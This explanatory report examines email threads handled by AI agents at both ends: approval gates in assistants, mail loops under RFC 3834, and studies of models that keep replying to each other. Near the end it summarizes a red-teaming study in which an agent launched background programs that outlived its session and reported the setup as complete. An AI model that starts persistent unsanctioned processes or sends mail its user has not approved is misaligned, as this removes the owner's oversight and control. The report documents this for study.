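# Email threads with AI agents at both ends

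## How an email thread comes to have software at both ends

A two-agent thread is an email exchange in which software writes or reads for the person at each end. The software is a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce its own, with access to a mailbox so that it can read incoming mail and prepare outgoing mail. Programs answered mail long before language models existed. Out-of-office notices, for example, are sent by an automatic responder, the email standards' term for any program that answers mail by rule, and are much the same for every recipient. A language model writes a new reply to each message, and it can also summarize a page of someone else's prose in two lines.

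An email thread can come to have software at both ends without anyone planning it. One person uses a program to write an email from a few typed words, and the recipient uses a program to summarize the morning's mail. Each person chooses only for their own mailbox, and neither needs to know about the other's choice, because the email looks like any other unless the sending program marks it, for instance with an Auto-Submitted header.

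The programs do different jobs, though one product often does several. A drafting agent writes a message for a person, who may or may not check it before it goes out. A summarizing agent condenses incoming mail for its owner. A replying agent answers incoming mail without a person approving each answer. An approval gate is a point where the software must wait for a person to agree before it sends or accepts anything. A drafting agent and a replying agent can use the same model, and often the only difference between them is whether there is an approval gate before sending.

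### The supplier example

Suppose a buyer types a note to her drafting agent: "400 units at £12, by 14 March; a week later is fine if the price holds". The agent turns the note into a courteous email of several paragraphs. At the supplier's firm, a summarizing agent shortens the email to a couple of lines, which the sales manager reads on his phone. He types his own note, "£12 only if paid within 10 days", and his drafting agent turns it into another courteous email, which the buyer's summarizing agent shortens.

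Each note contains a condition. The buyer will wait until 21 March, but only at £12 a unit, or £4,800 for the lot. The supplier will sell at £12, but only for quick payment, and he didn't specify whether the ten days run from the order, the invoice or the delivery. Anyone who saw both notes would quickly see that the payment terms still have to be settled, but nobody in the thread sees both. Each message exists as the sender's note, the email and the reader's summary. Only the email is sent, while the note stays in the sender's software and the summary in the reader's. The stored thread therefore consists of two emails that perhaps neither person read in full, and it lacks the words that each of them wrote or read.

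### The parts of an email

An email has a body and a header. The header is a block of labeled lines that mail programs mostly hide. Its From line gives the author's address. An optional Reply-To line directs answers to a different address; without it, answers go to the From address. When the sending side hands the message over for delivery, it also supplies a return path, which is the address for failure notices. Automatic responses should go there too.

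These addresses are usually the same in ordinary personal mail, but they can easily differ when an agent is involved. The buyer's email could have her own address in the From line, a Reply-To address for a mailbox that her agent monitors, and a return path belonging to the company that runs the agent. A supplier who pressed "reply" would be writing to the software, and he might not notice.

The sending software also gives each message an identifier that no other message should share. When somebody replies to a message, the mail program copies its identifier into a line called In-Reply-To and adds it to a line called References, which lists the earlier messages in the conversation. The receiving program uses these lines to group messages into a thread, and some programs also compare subject lines. If an agent composes a new message without these lines, the message may appear to start a separate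 conversation, even when its text answers an earlier one. An identifier distinguishes a message from others but is not evidence that a person wrote or read it.

### Four arrangements

Two-agent threads differ mainly in which steps still need a person's approval. In the least automated arrangement, a person approves a draft and software then summarizes it for another person. For example, a buyer reads the email her agent wrote, changes a sentence and sends it, and the supplier reads only the summary.

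People can also approve drafts at both ends. The supplier's agent now writes his answer, and he looks it over before it goes. This may be less safe than it sounds, because a person can approve a reply without opening the email it answers. The supplier could check every word of his own message about payment within ten days and still know the buyer's terms only from two lines on a phone. If both people work this way, each email has at most one careful reader, the person who sends it.

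Sending can be automatic at only one end, as when the supplier's agent answers emails to his orders mailbox by itself while the buyer still approves what she sends. The agent replies within seconds at any hour, but the thread waits whenever it is the buyer's turn. She may not know that she is the only person who has to act for it to continue.

Automatic sending at both ends removes that pause. Two agents can go from a first request to something that reads like an agreement while the buyer and the supplier are both asleep, because ordinary email doesn't require the exchange to wait for a person. The exchange continues until one of the programs meets a stopping condition or has nothing left to answer.

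A thread can switch between these arrangements partway through. The buyer may approve her first email on Monday, then tell her agent on Tuesday to handle the rest. The supplier would see no change, except perhaps faster replies.

### One provider at both ends

Gmail already has the tools for the mildest arrangement. Google's announcement of the January 2026 update, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, lists three that are free. One summarizes the key points of a conversation with dozens of replies when the reader opens it. Help Me Write drafts or polishes emails. Suggested Replies offers one-click answers in the user's style, which the user can edit before approving.

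Google says Gmail has 3 billion users, but the free tools reached far fewer people. The rollout began in the United States, in English. According to Google's help page *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*, as of May 2026 personal accounts without a paid plan still had these features only in the United States, while subscribers could use the summaries and Help Me Write worldwide in eight languages. Two Americans with free accounts can therefore email each other, one using Google's software to draft a message and the other using it to summarize the thread. The summaries are for long conversations, so the two-message supplier thread would probably have to grow before Gmail summarized it.

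With Gmail's AI features, the user still presses send. In an interview for *Google's guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types of AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Blake Barnes, the Google vice president in charge of Gmail, described the user as the "ultimate arbiter" of what goes out. He said Gmail will move toward suggesting actions for the user to approve, and will eventually offer an option to answer certain kinds of email automatically. That option would put a replying agent inside the mail program that billions of people already have. Lichtenberg also reports that Gmail's summaries cite the emails behind them so that users can check, which helps a reader who has some reason to doubt a summary.

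### Which assistants send without approval

The personal assistants of autumn 2026 go further than Gmail, because they run in the cloud and keep working on a task after the user has put the phone away. The four relevant here are Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots (part of ChatGPT), Anthropic's Claude Duet, and Google's Gemini Spark (since renamed Tasks). All four companies say their assistant asks before it sends email, but the details leave room for exceptions, which differ between assistants.

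Ordinary ChatGPT, by comparison, has a very simple approval step. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* found that it can send mail through a connected Gmail or Outlook account. In the test that iGeeksBlog's *I tried ChatGPT’s new send email feature* describes, a dialog showed exactly what ChatGPT was about to send, and the user had to click Allow.

Muse came out in the United States on 8 September 2026. It seeks approval before sending an email but completes some "low-risk" tasks without asking, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails*. In TechRadar's *I tried Meta's new Muse AI agent*, Muse found an unopened message from the power company about a check on some solar panels, offered to reply once the reviewer had picked a date, and a minute later showed a draft awaiting approval. According to the Reuters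 report in Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026), however, Muse can send emails autonomously, and a separate agent monitors its planned actions and makes it seek authorization "in certain cases".

The way Meta handles permission may be part of the explanation. *Muse reçoit sa propre adresse mail pour agir à votre place*, from menow.fr, says a user can grant permission for a single action, a whole task or a service. If the buyer gave Muse permission for the whole task of arranging the order, she might approve once and Muse would send several emails. Her drafting agent would have become a replying agent, though she had never chosen a setting by that name.

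OpenAI presented Dots on 29 September, three weeks after Muse, as CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported. When a dot has no assigned task and looks for useful background work, it can read messages but not send them, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. For assigned work, users set when a dot must ask for confirmation, though some actions, such as changing a password, always need a person, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила dots* (2026). A later announcement, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, mentions a dot that drafts an email and waits for approval to send it, but as an example of following the user's instructions, not as a rule for every email. OpenAI adds that dots have become less likely to ask for permission the user has already given, but still check before "important actions".

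Anthropic's description of when Claude Duet asks for approval narrowed within days. Duet launched in October as a preview for some paying subscribers in the United States. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* quotes the company's promise at launch that the assistant "checks with you before it acts on your behalf". In a more specific statement in ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026), the company lists sending a message among the things Duet asks about first. Four days later, Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) gave a fuller account, in which the approval covers "potentially sensitive messages" and the request shows the user the content and the recipients. The article lists payments and account creation, but not messages, as actions that need approval every time.

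On this reading, a routine email might pass with only an automated check. Anthropic runs a separate program that judges whether each action matches what the user intended, and The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reports that such a program approves the actions that are not sent to the user for approval. It is hard to guess whether "£12 only if paid within 10 days" counts as sensitive, because it contains no health record or card number but could still cost somebody money. Anthropic says it worries that people who are asked too often will learn to approve requests without considering them.

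When Google announced Spark in May 2026, it said Spark would ask before taking high-stakes actions such as spending money or sending emails, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini Spark is an agentic AI assistant*. In November Google renamed it Tasks and opened it free to users in six countries. The reports of that change, UA.News' *Google opens free access to Tasks AI mode* and Punto Informatico's *Gemini Tasks, cos'è e come funziona l'assistente AI gratuito di Google*, mention permission for sensitive actions and give purchases as the example, but do not mention email in that context. They may have left it out for brevity, so the omission is weak evidence that Google dropped its earlier promise.

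These descriptions come mostly from the companies themselves, with one or two from reviewers. According to them, the assistants initially require approval for each email, and users of at least Muse and Dots can loosen that requirement. The descriptions do not establish how often any of the four assistants sends a message that its user has not seen.

One user's habits show how a person can end up in a thread with agents at both ends while writing every word himself. In *Blame My AI Agent*, a column of 25 November, Siegler (2026) describes letting Muse, Dots and Duet read his mail. Each gives him a morning summary, and in Muse he has built a running list of messages that need an answer. The agents also offer drafts, which he always turns down because he wants to know what goes out in his name and what he is "signing up for", and because he finds reviewing drafts tedious, not because he thinks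 they are bad.

At first Siegler also checked his inbox himself, but after a few months he has grown comfortable leaving that to the agents. If the buyer's drafting agent wrote to him, he would see her email only as an item on a list, or not at all if the agents classed it as unimportant. He is a technology columnist who tests several of these products at once, so his habits are weak evidence of most people's. But he trusts agents more readily to read his email than to write it, and if others do too, agents that summarize email will spread before agents that reply to it.

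### Mailboxes made for agents

An agent can also have its own mailbox instead of working in a person's. Meta now gives Muse an address ending in @muse.ai, separate from the user's account, which Muse can use to contact people and carry on with a task. Bell (2026) notes in *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* that cautious users can forward particular messages without giving the agent access to their whole inbox. OpenAI says a dot will soon have an address too, so that a user can copy it into a scheduling thread and let it find a time that suits everyone.

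Other companies sell such mailboxes to developers. AgentMail, a San Francisco firm, raised $6 million on the expectation that agents will communicate by ordinary email and need no new protocol, according to HotNews' *De ce vrea o companie din San Francisco să creeze conturi*. The company reasons that an email address already works as a kind of identity across the internet, so an agent with one can use almost any online service. AgentMail also lets agents open accounts without a person's help. It reports that some agents had begun to do so unprompted after finding its website through a search, though this is a seller's claim about its own product.

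Zoho, a business software company, offers a similar service called AgentInbox. According to Foroudian (2026), in *AgentInbox for AI email automation*, each agent gets its own mailbox, access credentials and activity log. The service alerts the developer's program as soon as a message arrives, and the program can answer through the same interface. The free plan allows 100 emails a day, and a plan at $29 a month allows 25,000 a day, or about 17 a minute. Foroudian mentions no approval gate, so a developer who wanted one would presumably have to build it. Customer support is one of the suggested uses, and a support mailbox set up this way would put software at one end of the thread whenever a customer wrote in.

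### How common such threads are

Nobody seems to have published a count or serious estimate of two-agent threads, and the documented cases mostly have software at only one end. Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* collects four emails from August and September 2026 whose senders presented themselves as AI agents, including a sales pitch to Kgomo himself. One came from a self-described AI journalist, which explained that a person reviews what it publishes. Kgomo notes that this does not mean a person approved the email. In Danjou's *An AI Agent Emailed Me*, a software founder answers a cold email with a question about customers, learns from the reply that he has been writing to an agent, and continues the conversation himself.

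Adoption figures do not show how many threads have software at both ends. The Indian Express cites an estimate by Sensor Tower, a market research firm, of about 2.8 million Muse downloads in the first two weeks, but people who download Muse may not connect a mailbox, and those who do may not correspond with anyone else who uses an agent. Outside observers have difficulty counting these threads because an email drafted by software need not be marked as such, and a summary never leaves the reader's software. A provider such as Google is better placed to count them when both correspondents use its service. Kgomo makes a similar point about agent outreach, where any claim about scale would need delivery records and a defined period of observation.

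If one person in ten lets an agent write or read their mail, and using an agent doesn't affect whom people write to, one exchange in a hundred would have an agent at both ends. If three people in ten do, the share would be nine in a hundred. The true share could well be higher for the same number of users, since colleagues often get the same software from their employer and email each other frequently.

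## How automatic replies loop in ordinary email

A mail loop is a series of messages in which each automatic message triggers another. It can start when two people are on vacation at the same time. Suppose the buyer turns on her out-of-office notice and then emails the supplier, who is already away with his own notice on. His responder sends her a notice that he is away. Her responder treats that notice as a new message and sends him a notice that she is away. His responder then answers her notice in the same way.

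Every message has a valid address and is delivered, and each responder works as its owner set it up to, so nothing in this exchange counts as an error. If each answer takes two seconds, the two programs will have sent 108,000 notices by Monday morning, 60 hours later.

*Problems with automatic ("answering machine") mail responders* (dm, 1985) describes a loop on the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. Someone added a vacation notice to their mail system, told their friends about it and went away. One friend copied the feature, wrote back to say so, and went away as well. The two programs answered each other until one of the machines ran out of disk space. The story has no names or dates and may have been exaggerated. *Cascading Autoresponder Loops* (Woodhouse, 2002) answers a question from Benjamin Young, who had an automatic responder on his own address. When he wrote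 to a support address that opened a ticket for every incoming message, he usually got about 300 tickets in ten minutes, and they stopped only when he blocked the address.

### When one message causes several

*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), also known as RFC 3834, is the main standard for automatic responders. It defines what programmers call "sorcerer's apprentice mode" as a fault in which one incoming message causes several outgoing ones, each of which triggers the same fault on arrival. The name comes from the tale of the enchanted broom that multiplies when the apprentice chops it up.

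*mail loops* (Evermann, 2001) reports a loop on a mailing list run by a program called Mailman. A man sent a request to the list's automatic address, then left on vacation with Outlook set to send vacation notices. Mailman answered the request, and Outlook replied with two notices. Mailman could not read either as a command, so it returned an error message for each. Outlook answered those two messages with four notices. At that rate, the tenth round would have produced 1,024 notices and the twentieth more than a million.

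The arithmetic depends on one number, the growth factor g, which is the average number of automatic replies that each message causes. A first message causes g replies, those replies cause g² more, and so on. As long as g is below 1, the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

With g = 0.9, which a spam filter could produce by discarding one notice in ten, this comes to 10 messages, including the first. With g = 0.5 the total is 2, and with g = 0.99 it is 100. If every message causes exactly one reply, as with the two vacation notices, g is 1 and the exchange never ends by itself. If g is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and even g = 1.1 gives about 117 messages in the fiftieth round of replies.

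These totals are averages, so one exchange with g = 0.9 might end at once and another might run to forty messages. If the two ends have different factors, their product determines how the volume changes with each round trip. In Evermann's loop, Outlook sent two messages for each one it received and Mailman sent one, so the volume doubled every round trip. If either factor is zero, so is the product. A responder that never answered automatic mail therefore could not get into a loop with any other, provided it could tell which mail was automatic.

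Mailing lists make a loop worse even when g is only 1. *Autoresponders* (González Berdasco, 2022) describes an out-of-office notice that went to a list at RIPE, a forum for network operators in and around Europe. The list distributed the notice to its members, including the person who was away, whose autoresponder then sent another copy to the list. The list received 477 copies, which would mean 477,000 deliveries on a list with a thousand members. In December 2001, an administrator reported in *loops with "out of office/vacation" autoresponders* that 5,000 messages had gone to the members of a new list before anyone caught the loop.

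Loops can also form between one person and the list's software. A bug report, Launchpad's *Infinite loops with Auto-Reply*, describes someone who returned from vacation to 3,500 messages from Mailman, each telling her that one of her own vacation notices was waiting for a moderator's approval.

### Why counting deliveries does not stop replies

Mail servers have a general protection against loops, but it works on forwarding loops rather than reply loops. In a forwarding loop, servers pass one message around in a circle, for example because the buyer's old account forwards to her new one and the new one forwards back. Each server that handles the message adds a line beginning "Received:" to its header, and eventually a server rejects the message because it has too many of these lines.

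The RFC Editor's *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (2008), also known as RFC 5321, is the standard for moving mail between servers. Section 6.3 describes this count as effective but "rarely optimal" and recommends a high threshold, normally at least 100 lines. In May 2026, *Revision of core Email specifications*, a status page from the IETF, which writes internet standards, listed a successor as awaiting publication. The draft of that successor keeps the passage word for word.

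Counting Received lines doesn't catch a loop of replies, because each reply is a new message with a new header. If mail between the buyer and the supplier passes through four servers, every notice arrives with four Received lines, however many notices came before it. The 2008 standard's section on loops has no rule for carrying the count over from a message to its reply. Axway's *Detecting routing and message loops using EMF*, a support page for a commercial mail product, describes a similar limit. The product automatically detects a forwarding loop at 100 Received lines, but for a loop of separate messages, the administrator has to work out what the messages have in common and write a rule to stop them.

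A responder could detect loops by copying the old header lines into its reply. *Tools in the war on mail loops* (Bernstein, 1997) describes this approach in qmail, Bernstein's mail server software. Some of qmail's automatic programs keep the incoming message's Received lines when they reply and add a Delivered-To line containing their own address. If a program later receives a message with its own Delivered-To line in the header, it has found a loop and stops. This works only if the program at the other end also keeps these lines. If that program writes a fresh header for each reply, the Delivered-To line is lost and the loop isn't detected this way.

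This method is known as hop counting, and Bernstein calls it "a weapon of last resort" even against forwarding loops. He imagines a user with three accounts, each forwarding to the other two, so the number of copies doubles at every step. With a limit of 50 hops, a person who wrote to one of these accounts would receive 2⁵⁰ failure notices, or about 1.1 quadrillion. If at least two of the three servers used Delivered-To lines, the sender would receive only a few.

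A much lower limit would catch loops sooner but would also reject good mail. In *suspected mail loop* (2023), an administrator traced one suspicious message and found it had legitimately passed through 29 servers. Another participant's servers had a limit of 50, which is also the default in Postfix, a widely used mail server. That limit is half what the standard recommends, but it would still let the 29-server message through.

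### What RFC 3834 asks of a responder

Moore's standard for automatic replies, like other internet standards, uses capitalized words to show how binding a rule is: MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation that a programmer may set aside for good reason, and MAY for an option. Responders MUST NOT answer every message blindly, but most of the specific rules against loops are only recommendations.

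Under two of the rules, a responder should add an Auto-Submitted line with the value "auto-replied" to each answer, and it should not answer a message whose Auto-Submitted line has any value other than "no". The value "auto-generated" is for automatic mail that isn't a reply, such as a nightly report. The value "no" is optional and means that a person originated the message. Dovetail Software's *Avoid Mickey Mouse Email Loops* shows that this takes little programming. One short function adds the mark to outgoing answers, and another checks incoming mail for it.

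The mark is for messages sent automatically, and Moore asks that programs leave it off messages that a person submitted manually. The buyer's original email would therefore presumably go unmarked, because she sent it herself, even though her drafting agent wrote most of it. An answer from a replying agent would fit the definition of "auto-replied".

A responder acting for one person should send its answer only to the return path of the incoming message, not to the From or Reply-To address. It may also leave the return path of its own answer empty, so that a responder at the other end has no address to reply to. The RFC Editor standard requires mail servers to do the same with every failure notice. It also forbids them to send a failure notice about any message whose return path is empty, so a failed notice cannot cause another.

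Sending automatic replies only to the return path also protects mailing lists. People sometimes put a list's address in the Reply-To line to keep a discussion on the list, and an out-of-office notice sent there would reach every member. For similar reasons, Moore recommends sending out-of-office notices only when the incoming message names the owner's address as a recipient, which list mail often doesn't do.

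The standards differ slightly on empty return paths. Woodhouse told Young that the ticket system should have used one. Moore's standard only permits it, and the 2008 transfer standard recommends a real return path unless another standard requires an empty one. A programmer can satisfy both standards by using a real address that never replies automatically, which Moore's standard also allows.

Moore (2004) also recommends that a responder send the same absence notice to the same person no more than once in several days, with seven days as the default. This is a stop rule, a condition that ends an automatic exchange. To apply it, the responder needs only a record of who has already received a notice. ddb (1985) reported in *Automatic mail answerers* that the mail system of the VMS operating system already worked this way.

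When only one side follows a rule, the result depends greatly on which rule it is. The table below gives the number of messages in the vacation exchange, including the buyer's original email. It assumes that a responder that does not follow the return-path rules replies to the From address and puts an ordinary return path on its notices.

| Rules | Both responders follow them | Only the supplier's does | Only the buyer's does |
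|---|---|---|---|
| Mark answers as automatic; do not answer marked mail | 2 | No end | No end |
| Leave the return path empty; answer only the return path | 2 | No end | No end |
| Send each person one notice in seven days | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A mark works only if the program at the other end checks for it. If the supplier's responder follows the rules and the buyer's does not, the supplier's notice carries the mark, but the buyer's responder answers it anyway. The buyer's notice has no mark, so the supplier's responder handles it like a message she typed. Empty return paths fail in the same way.

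The seven-day rule needs no cooperation from the other program, so it is the best protection against a badly written responder. But a program that wrote from a new address each time, as a ticket system might do for each case, would look like a new person. The rule also covers only repeated absence notices, so it does not limit a ticket system that acknowledges every message or an agent that words each reply differently.

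A limit on the total number of automatic replies would cover more cases. Haardt (2004), in *How to avoid infinite autorespose loop ?*, quotes an administrator who accepted the return-path rules but also wanted a limit to defend against "complete idiots at the other end". Choosing the number is difficult. When a participant in another discussion suggested allowing each user ten messages a day, Von Rospach (2001), in *mail loops*, replied that the limit would block him from several lists where he wrote often.

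A loop that von Rospach reported shows the purpose of Moore's rule on length, which recommends brief, plain-text answers that do not repeat significant parts of the incoming message. His list software had spent more than three months exchanging mail with somebody's "I don't work here any more" notice. The list software replied each time that it did not recognize the command, and both programs attached the entire previous message. The message had grown from about 2 kilobytes to 90 megabytes when he found it by accident. By then, the time for a round trip had increased from two hours to about 18 hours.

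His figures don't quite agree. He says each round trip added 12 kilobytes, so the message would have needed about 7,500 trips to reach 90 megabytes, but three months at two hours a trip allows only about 1,100. Either the loop was much older than he thought or the message grew faster than he remembered. Either program could have prevented the growth on its own by leaving out the old text. No message would then have exceeded about 12 kilobytes, though the loop would have continued.

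### Why the rules are often missing

A program can ignore all these recommendations and still deliver mail, which may be why they are easy to forget. The responder in the RIPE incident broke several of them 18 years after Moore published the standard. According to González Berdasco, it answered every message without a waiting period, answered mailing-list messages even though the list had labeled them correctly, and answered its own notice. It also started only on the day its owner returned to the office.

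Software makers have sometimes switched automatic replies off. In Exchange 2010, Microsoft's mail server, they were off by default for outside addresses because of the risk of loops, according to Microsoft's *mitigating mail loops when using auto reply in exchange 2010*. This protects everyone from loops, but outside correspondents don't receive a notice.

Marking all mail from software by default has problems too. When developers of Django, a toolkit for building websites, considered adding an Auto-Submitted line to all the email it sends, Edmunds, in *Add RFC 3834 Auto-Submitted header to emails by default*, objected that the change would break sites whose email delivery service does not allow the line. He added that people also use Django programs to answer support requests by hand. The mark would be wrong on those answers and could suppress a vacation notice that the support worker would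 want to see. The information about whether a person was involved is likely to be available only in the program that sends the message, so each developer has to add the mark in the right places.

### Slowing a loop down

In July 2008, participants on a standards mailing list discussed how to prevent loops among mail filters that email their owners a notification when a message arrives. One participant, Ned Freed, had suggested that the Auto-Submitted line identify the particular program that sent each message, so that the program could recognize its own mail if it came back. Another option was to copy the Received lines from the incoming message into the notification. Freed considered that a clumsy fix, because those lines would record the route of a different message.

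Gulbrandsen (2008), in *I-D Action:draft-ietf-sieve-notify-mailto-08.txt*, raised the possibility of slowing loops instead of preventing them. A filter would wait at least two minutes before sending a notification about any message that appeared to be automatic. He reasoned that a thousand messages a day is not so bad compared with 100,000. He himself preferred the simple Auto-Submitted rule, but the group needed a compromise.

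The two-minute delay would produce about the volume he had in mind. If both programs waited, a loop with one reply per message would run at 720 messages a day, and the vacation exchange would reach 1,800 notices over the weekend instead of 108,000. If only one program waited, the loop would run at up to 1,440 a day. A delay therefore helps even if only one program uses it, and it gives a person time to notice the loop before a mailbox fills. Some early networks had such a delay by accident. dm was thankful that machines on the UUCP network connected to exchange mail only once every few hours.

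Delaying replies helps much less when g is above 1. With two-minute waits at both ends, the number of notices in Evermann's loop would still have doubled every four minutes and passed a million per round in under an hour and a half.

### Servers that answer errors with errors

The same fault exists outside email. Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024), in *Loopy Hell(ow)*, studied network servers that answer small, separate packets of data, such as those that translate website names into numerical addresses. Some of these servers respond to an error message with another error message. If two of them start exchanging errors, they can continue indefinitely. An attacker can start the exchange by sending one server a single packet with the other server's address forged as the return address.

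Internet packets have a limit similar to email's hop count. Each packet carries a number, called its time to live, which every router reduces by one, and a router discards the packet when the number reaches zero. This keeps a packet from circulating among routers indefinitely, but it does not stop two servers from answering each other, because every answer is a new packet with a new number, just as every email reply has a new header.

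The researchers, at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, treated each server as a function that turns an incoming message into a reply. If server A answers message x with message y, and server B answers y with x, the two can loop forever. Longer cycles are also possible. To find loops, the team sent test messages to real servers, grouped the replies by meaning and looked for combinations that led back to an earlier message. They then confirmed a random sample of these by passing messages between pairs of servers at a controlled rate.

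Pan and colleagues found about 296,000 vulnerable servers. Among three widely used services, they counted more than 5.3 billion pairs that might loop, and their sample suggested that about 88 percent of those pairs would. They also found that few of the relevant standards explicitly prevent such loops, and that when a standard included optional advice against them, programmers did not always follow it.

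These results count servers with fairly fixed responses that could loop under attack. They do not measure how often such loops have happened, or how often email loops occur. When CISPA's *Loop DoS* (2024) announced the findings that March, Rossow said he knew of no case in which anyone had used the attack.

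## Why language-model agents keep replying to each other

An out-of-office notice is the same text every time, so a program can stop a loop of notices by checking whether it has already sent one, but a language-model agent writes a new reply each time. Suppose the buyer and the supplier both let their agents reply on their own. The supplier's agent confirms the price and offers to send a delivery schedule. The buyer's agent accepts the schedule and asks whether the cartons will have labels. The supplier's agent answers and offers a sample. No two of these emails match, and each gives the other agent something to respond to. A person who opened any of them would probably find it reasonable.

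RFC 3834 recommends the older remedy of not answering automatic mail, which would end this thread at its second message. That rule would also end every useful two-agent thread there, so anyone who wants agents to arrange an order has to switch it off. The thread then usually ends only when one of the models determines that the matter is settled.

Some software makes it hard for a model to act on that judgment. *How to build a multi-turn email conversation*, a guide from Nylas, which sells email tools to developers, includes sample code for an agent that replies to email. For each incoming message, the code either hands the thread to a person or sends whatever reply the model generates, with no option to send nothing. If the model wrote "no further reply is needed", the code would send that sentence as another email.

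### How long an exchange lasts

Let s be the chance that a thread ends after any given message because the receiving agent doesn't answer it. If s is the same for every message, the thread behaves like a mail loop with a growth factor of 1 − s, so its expected length, including the first message, is 1/s messages. A thread with s = 0.2 lasts 5 messages on average, and one with s = 0.02 lasts 50. With s = 0.02, about 13 percent of threads go past 100 messages, twice the average.

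Only one of the two agents needs to be ready to stop for a thread to end. For example, if the buyer's agent always answers and the supplier's agent stops half the time, a thread that the buyer's agent opens lasts three messages on average.

In practice s will change during a thread. It should rise once the price, date and payment terms are settled, but it could fall if the agents drift into pleasantries that have no natural end. Suppose the chance of stopping is 1/2 after the first message, 1/3 after the second, 1/4 after the third, and so on. Every such thread ends eventually, but the chance that it lasts more than n messages is 1/(n + 1), and the average length is infinite. The length of threads between models therefore depends heavily on whether the chance of stopping rises or falls as they go on.

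### What models write in long conversations

The studies of this question use chat or simulation, not email. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one on each side. Another model scored every turn. Agreement with the previous turn, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.28 early in the debates to 0.69 at the end, and the score for rebuttal fell from 0.16 to 0.06. The conversations also moved steadily away from their opening topics. In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite ended up thanking and praising each other in stock phrases and had almost stopped arguing.

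A filter for repeated messages would catch some of these exchanges. Ko and Geiping measured how much wording each turn shared with the one before, on a scale where 1 means identical text. The overlap rose to between 0.67 and 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, but only to about 0.2 for Grok and Claude. A filter set at 0.5 would eventually stop the first group but miss the second. It might also stop a legitimate order confirmation, which has to repeat the order.

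Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself. In one debate between two copies of Haiku, it wrote that it needed to "gently interrupt this pattern". Claude Opus, a larger model, turned to symbolic reflection when it debated itself, and near the end its messages shrank to phrases such as "Stillness shared" and "Here." When Haiku debated other models, they too began to write more about ending the conversation. But the experiment always ran for its planned number of turns, so no model could end it. The results therefore show what models write when they have to keep replying, as an email agent does if it has no way to stay silent.

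Older models fell into cruder repetition. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Llama 2 and Mistral Nemo continued each other's text. In 35 of 50 conversations, the models were repeating the same or similar text within 25 rounds. These were base models, without the training that makes a model follow instructions, and each saw only the other's latest output, so they are a poor guide to the assistants that people now connect to their mail.

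Anthropic has run similar conversations between two copies of one of its models, with no task to complete. According to Ko and Geiping, more than 90 percent of those between copies of Claude Opus 4 went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. In Asterisk's interview *Claude Finds God*, a researcher remembers "spirals of gratitude", and the interviewer mentions the writer Scott Alexander's explanation that a slight inclination to be nice and helpful grows as each copy responds to the other. In a transcript reproduced in the forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, the copies announce silence, and then one sends another message containing only the word "Silence" in brackets.

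The endings have changed in later models, but stopping is still difficult. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview in April as the company's most capable model to date. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online digest of part of that system card, reports that about 55 percent of the model's conversations with itself ended in a loop about the conversation. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had more often ended theirs by exchanging emojis, in roughly 57 to 66 percent of cases. In a typical Mythos conversation, the two copies tried several times to conclude, with thanks and emojis, and then had trouble stopping.

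Agents with work to do can behave in the same way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes the second phase of an experiment in which agents ran small shops for Anthropic. It reproduces messages in which Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent, announces an "ultimate final achievement" and Claudius, the shopkeeper agent, answers with an "ultimate final response and conclusion". An agent can reply even to a message announcing that the conversation is over, for example by congratulating the sender.

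Agents with a definite task and a way to finish it do much better. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 2,500 conversations, most of them between a customer's agent and a seller's agent, about hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. Every agent had a tool for ending the conversation, and the software stopped any exchange once each side had taken 12 turns. About 93 percent of the conversations ended in a completed transaction. The supply conversations resemble the supplier example, so endless replies are not inevitable when agents negotiate an order.

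But a conversation can go wrong well before it reaches such a limit. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that after about seven turns, some agents began to take on the other side's role. A customer's agent, for example, might talk like the hotel. These exchanges could still end in a booking, so anyone who checked only whether the agents had finished would count them as successes.

### The looping case in *Agents of Chaos*

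The most detailed account of a loop between working agents is in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents fail. The agents had their own computers, email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service. They answered some routine email on their own, but the researchers tried to make them loop only on Discord.

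Two agents had seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one of them, Flux, offline. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more. This false alarm gave Shapira and colleagues the idea of producing a real loop, which they tried to do four times.

In the first of four attempts, the only one to end cleanly, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, kept checking at longer and longer intervals for about three minutes, and then stopped.

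The second request asked Ash to record the time of each check in the same file it was monitoring, so every check would produce another change. Ash gave the work to two background programs that had no stopping condition, then reported that the setup was complete. The programs kept running after the conversation ended.

In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation without help.

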